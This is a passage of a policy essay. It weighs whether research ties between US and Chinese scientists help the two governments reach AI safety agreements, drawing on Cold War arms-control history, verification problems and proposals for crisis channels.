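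One success is also weak evidence of how unofficial talks usually turn out. Researchers study Pugwash because the treaty followed, and hardly anyone writes about the many unofficial meetings that led to nothing. Rani accepts this and uses the case to show how much such talks can achieve at their best.

The relationships between Soviet and American scientists lasted into the 1980s. After President Ronald Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. They reminded the Americans of the discussions in the 1960s and asked whether they had changed their minds.

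### Where AI differs from missile defence

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that were expensive for the United States and the Soviet Union and might never have worked. AI already earns money for companies and helps armies, so the United States and China would give up far more by limiting it. It is also easier for a scientist to persuade a minister that a weapon is a waste of money than that a profitable product is too dangerous to sell.

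Compliance was also easier to check, because missile defences needed large radars and launch sites that satellites could photograph, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether its computers are training a model to find tumours or to break into networks.

In the 1960s, the leading Soviet physicists worked for the state and had access to its leaders. Today, companies hold much of the best knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the power to make agreements. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". A professor in an unofficial dialogue may have neither the latest technical knowledge nor access to ministers.

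Researchers in both countries can study the same open-weight AI models, an advantage weapons scientists lacked because they could never share live warheads.

### The evidence of 2026

Growing research ties are probably not the main cause of agreement. In 2026 the two governments promised more on AI than ever before, even though joint papers were not keeping pace with the growth of AI research and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in September that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet had become "increasingly limited".

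Governments can therefore make commitments without growing research ties. More immediate causes include the alarm over Mythos and trade talks that had already brought senior officials together. No public account traces the incident channel to a joint research project.

The events of 2026 don't rule out that older research ties helped. Many people can still know and trust colleagues in the other country years after new partnerships become rarer, just as joint papers keep appearing after researchers stop moving abroad. The scientists who signed the statements on red lines had often known each other for a long time, and some of their language may have reached officials.

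The history of US–China science suggests that scientific exchanges usually help improve relations only once political leaders want them to improve. The US National Academy of Sciences tried to restart exchanges with China in the 1960s but made little progress. After President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, about five delegations a year travelled in each direction, Hecker writes. Those exchanges gave both governments something useful to offer when they negotiated full diplomatic relations, which began in 1979.

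Research ties may matter more for the details of an agreement than for the decision to make one. Two presidents can agree on an incident channel without such ties, but defining an incident should be easier if specialists in both countries already use the same tests and terms. As the governments try to work out the details, it should become clearer whether a working agreement requires research ties. If officials and company engineers who have never worked together can settle the details quickly, ties are less important than their supporters think. If the work stalls because each side distrusts the other's measurements, the case for joint safety research is stronger.

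The number of joint papers is a poor measure of this kind of influence. Fairly small groups of scientists, some with access to their governments, conveyed the argument about missile defence. Ten such people meeting every few months could matter more for an AI agreement than a thousand joint papers on recognising objects in photographs. A rule that drove them away would damage diplomacy even if the number of papers hardly changed, and a large increase in ordinary joint research might not help diplomacy at all.

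### The sceptics and the replies

Sceptics can accept that scientists get on well and still doubt that the other government wants what the scientists want. China is behind in chips and in the best models, so it gains if talks persuade Washington to delay new controls. Xiao advises governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This fits the sceptics' suspicion, because Washington imposes most of the restrictions and would be restrained more than China. The advice also has an innocent reason, since officials rarely negotiate well just after a public insult. If China did hope to delay new controls in 2026, it gained little time, as the November chip rule shows.

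Talks also let each side study the other, which some former American officials see as a reason to hold them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu wanted to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and spoke openly of being able to exploit the vulnerabilities.

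This answers the American sceptic who thinks only China would learn something, but it is much less reassuring to a Chinese official deciding how frankly to describe a failed safety test. If both governments treat the talks as a way to collect intelligence, each will say as little as possible, and the talks will produce less of the shared understanding they were meant to build. Limiting the agenda to testing methods and dangers from criminals would help, because a government can discuss those without listing its own weak points.

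American scientists who visited China's nuclear weapons laboratories learned some of China's plans but not all of them. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the laboratory in Mianyang. Their hosts said that China would sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, but first wanted to carry out a few more tests to make its weapons safer. That same week, without telling the visitors, China exploded a device at its test site. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which found that the test was a step towards more advanced warheads. A test in 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive, and China signed the treaty that year. The hosts had been truthful about the treaty but had given only part of the reason for the tests, and their friendly relations with Los Alamos had not changed the test schedule.

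The strongest objection is that neither government can check the other's promises. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) finds it ironic that China calls on both countries to honour their words, given its record of industrial espionage and pressure on its neighbours. Harding discusses the Beijing summit as a whole and not the AI talks, but the same distrust applies to them. Chinese officials also complain about American restrictions, and Xiao notes that a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude.

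Xiao replies that distrust makes communication more necessary, because one government could mistake the other's AI accident for an attack and retaliate. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. The two countries could also draw up voluntary lists of cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has let Washington shape much of the discussion.

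The difficulty of verifying compliance matters less for these proposals than it would for a limit on development. If both countries agreed not to train models above a certain size and China secretly broke the agreement, the United States could fall behind by complying. A country that ignored calls on an emergency line would gain almost nothing, and its rival would soon find out. The main risk is that a government starts to rely on warnings from the other side and neglects its own monitoring.
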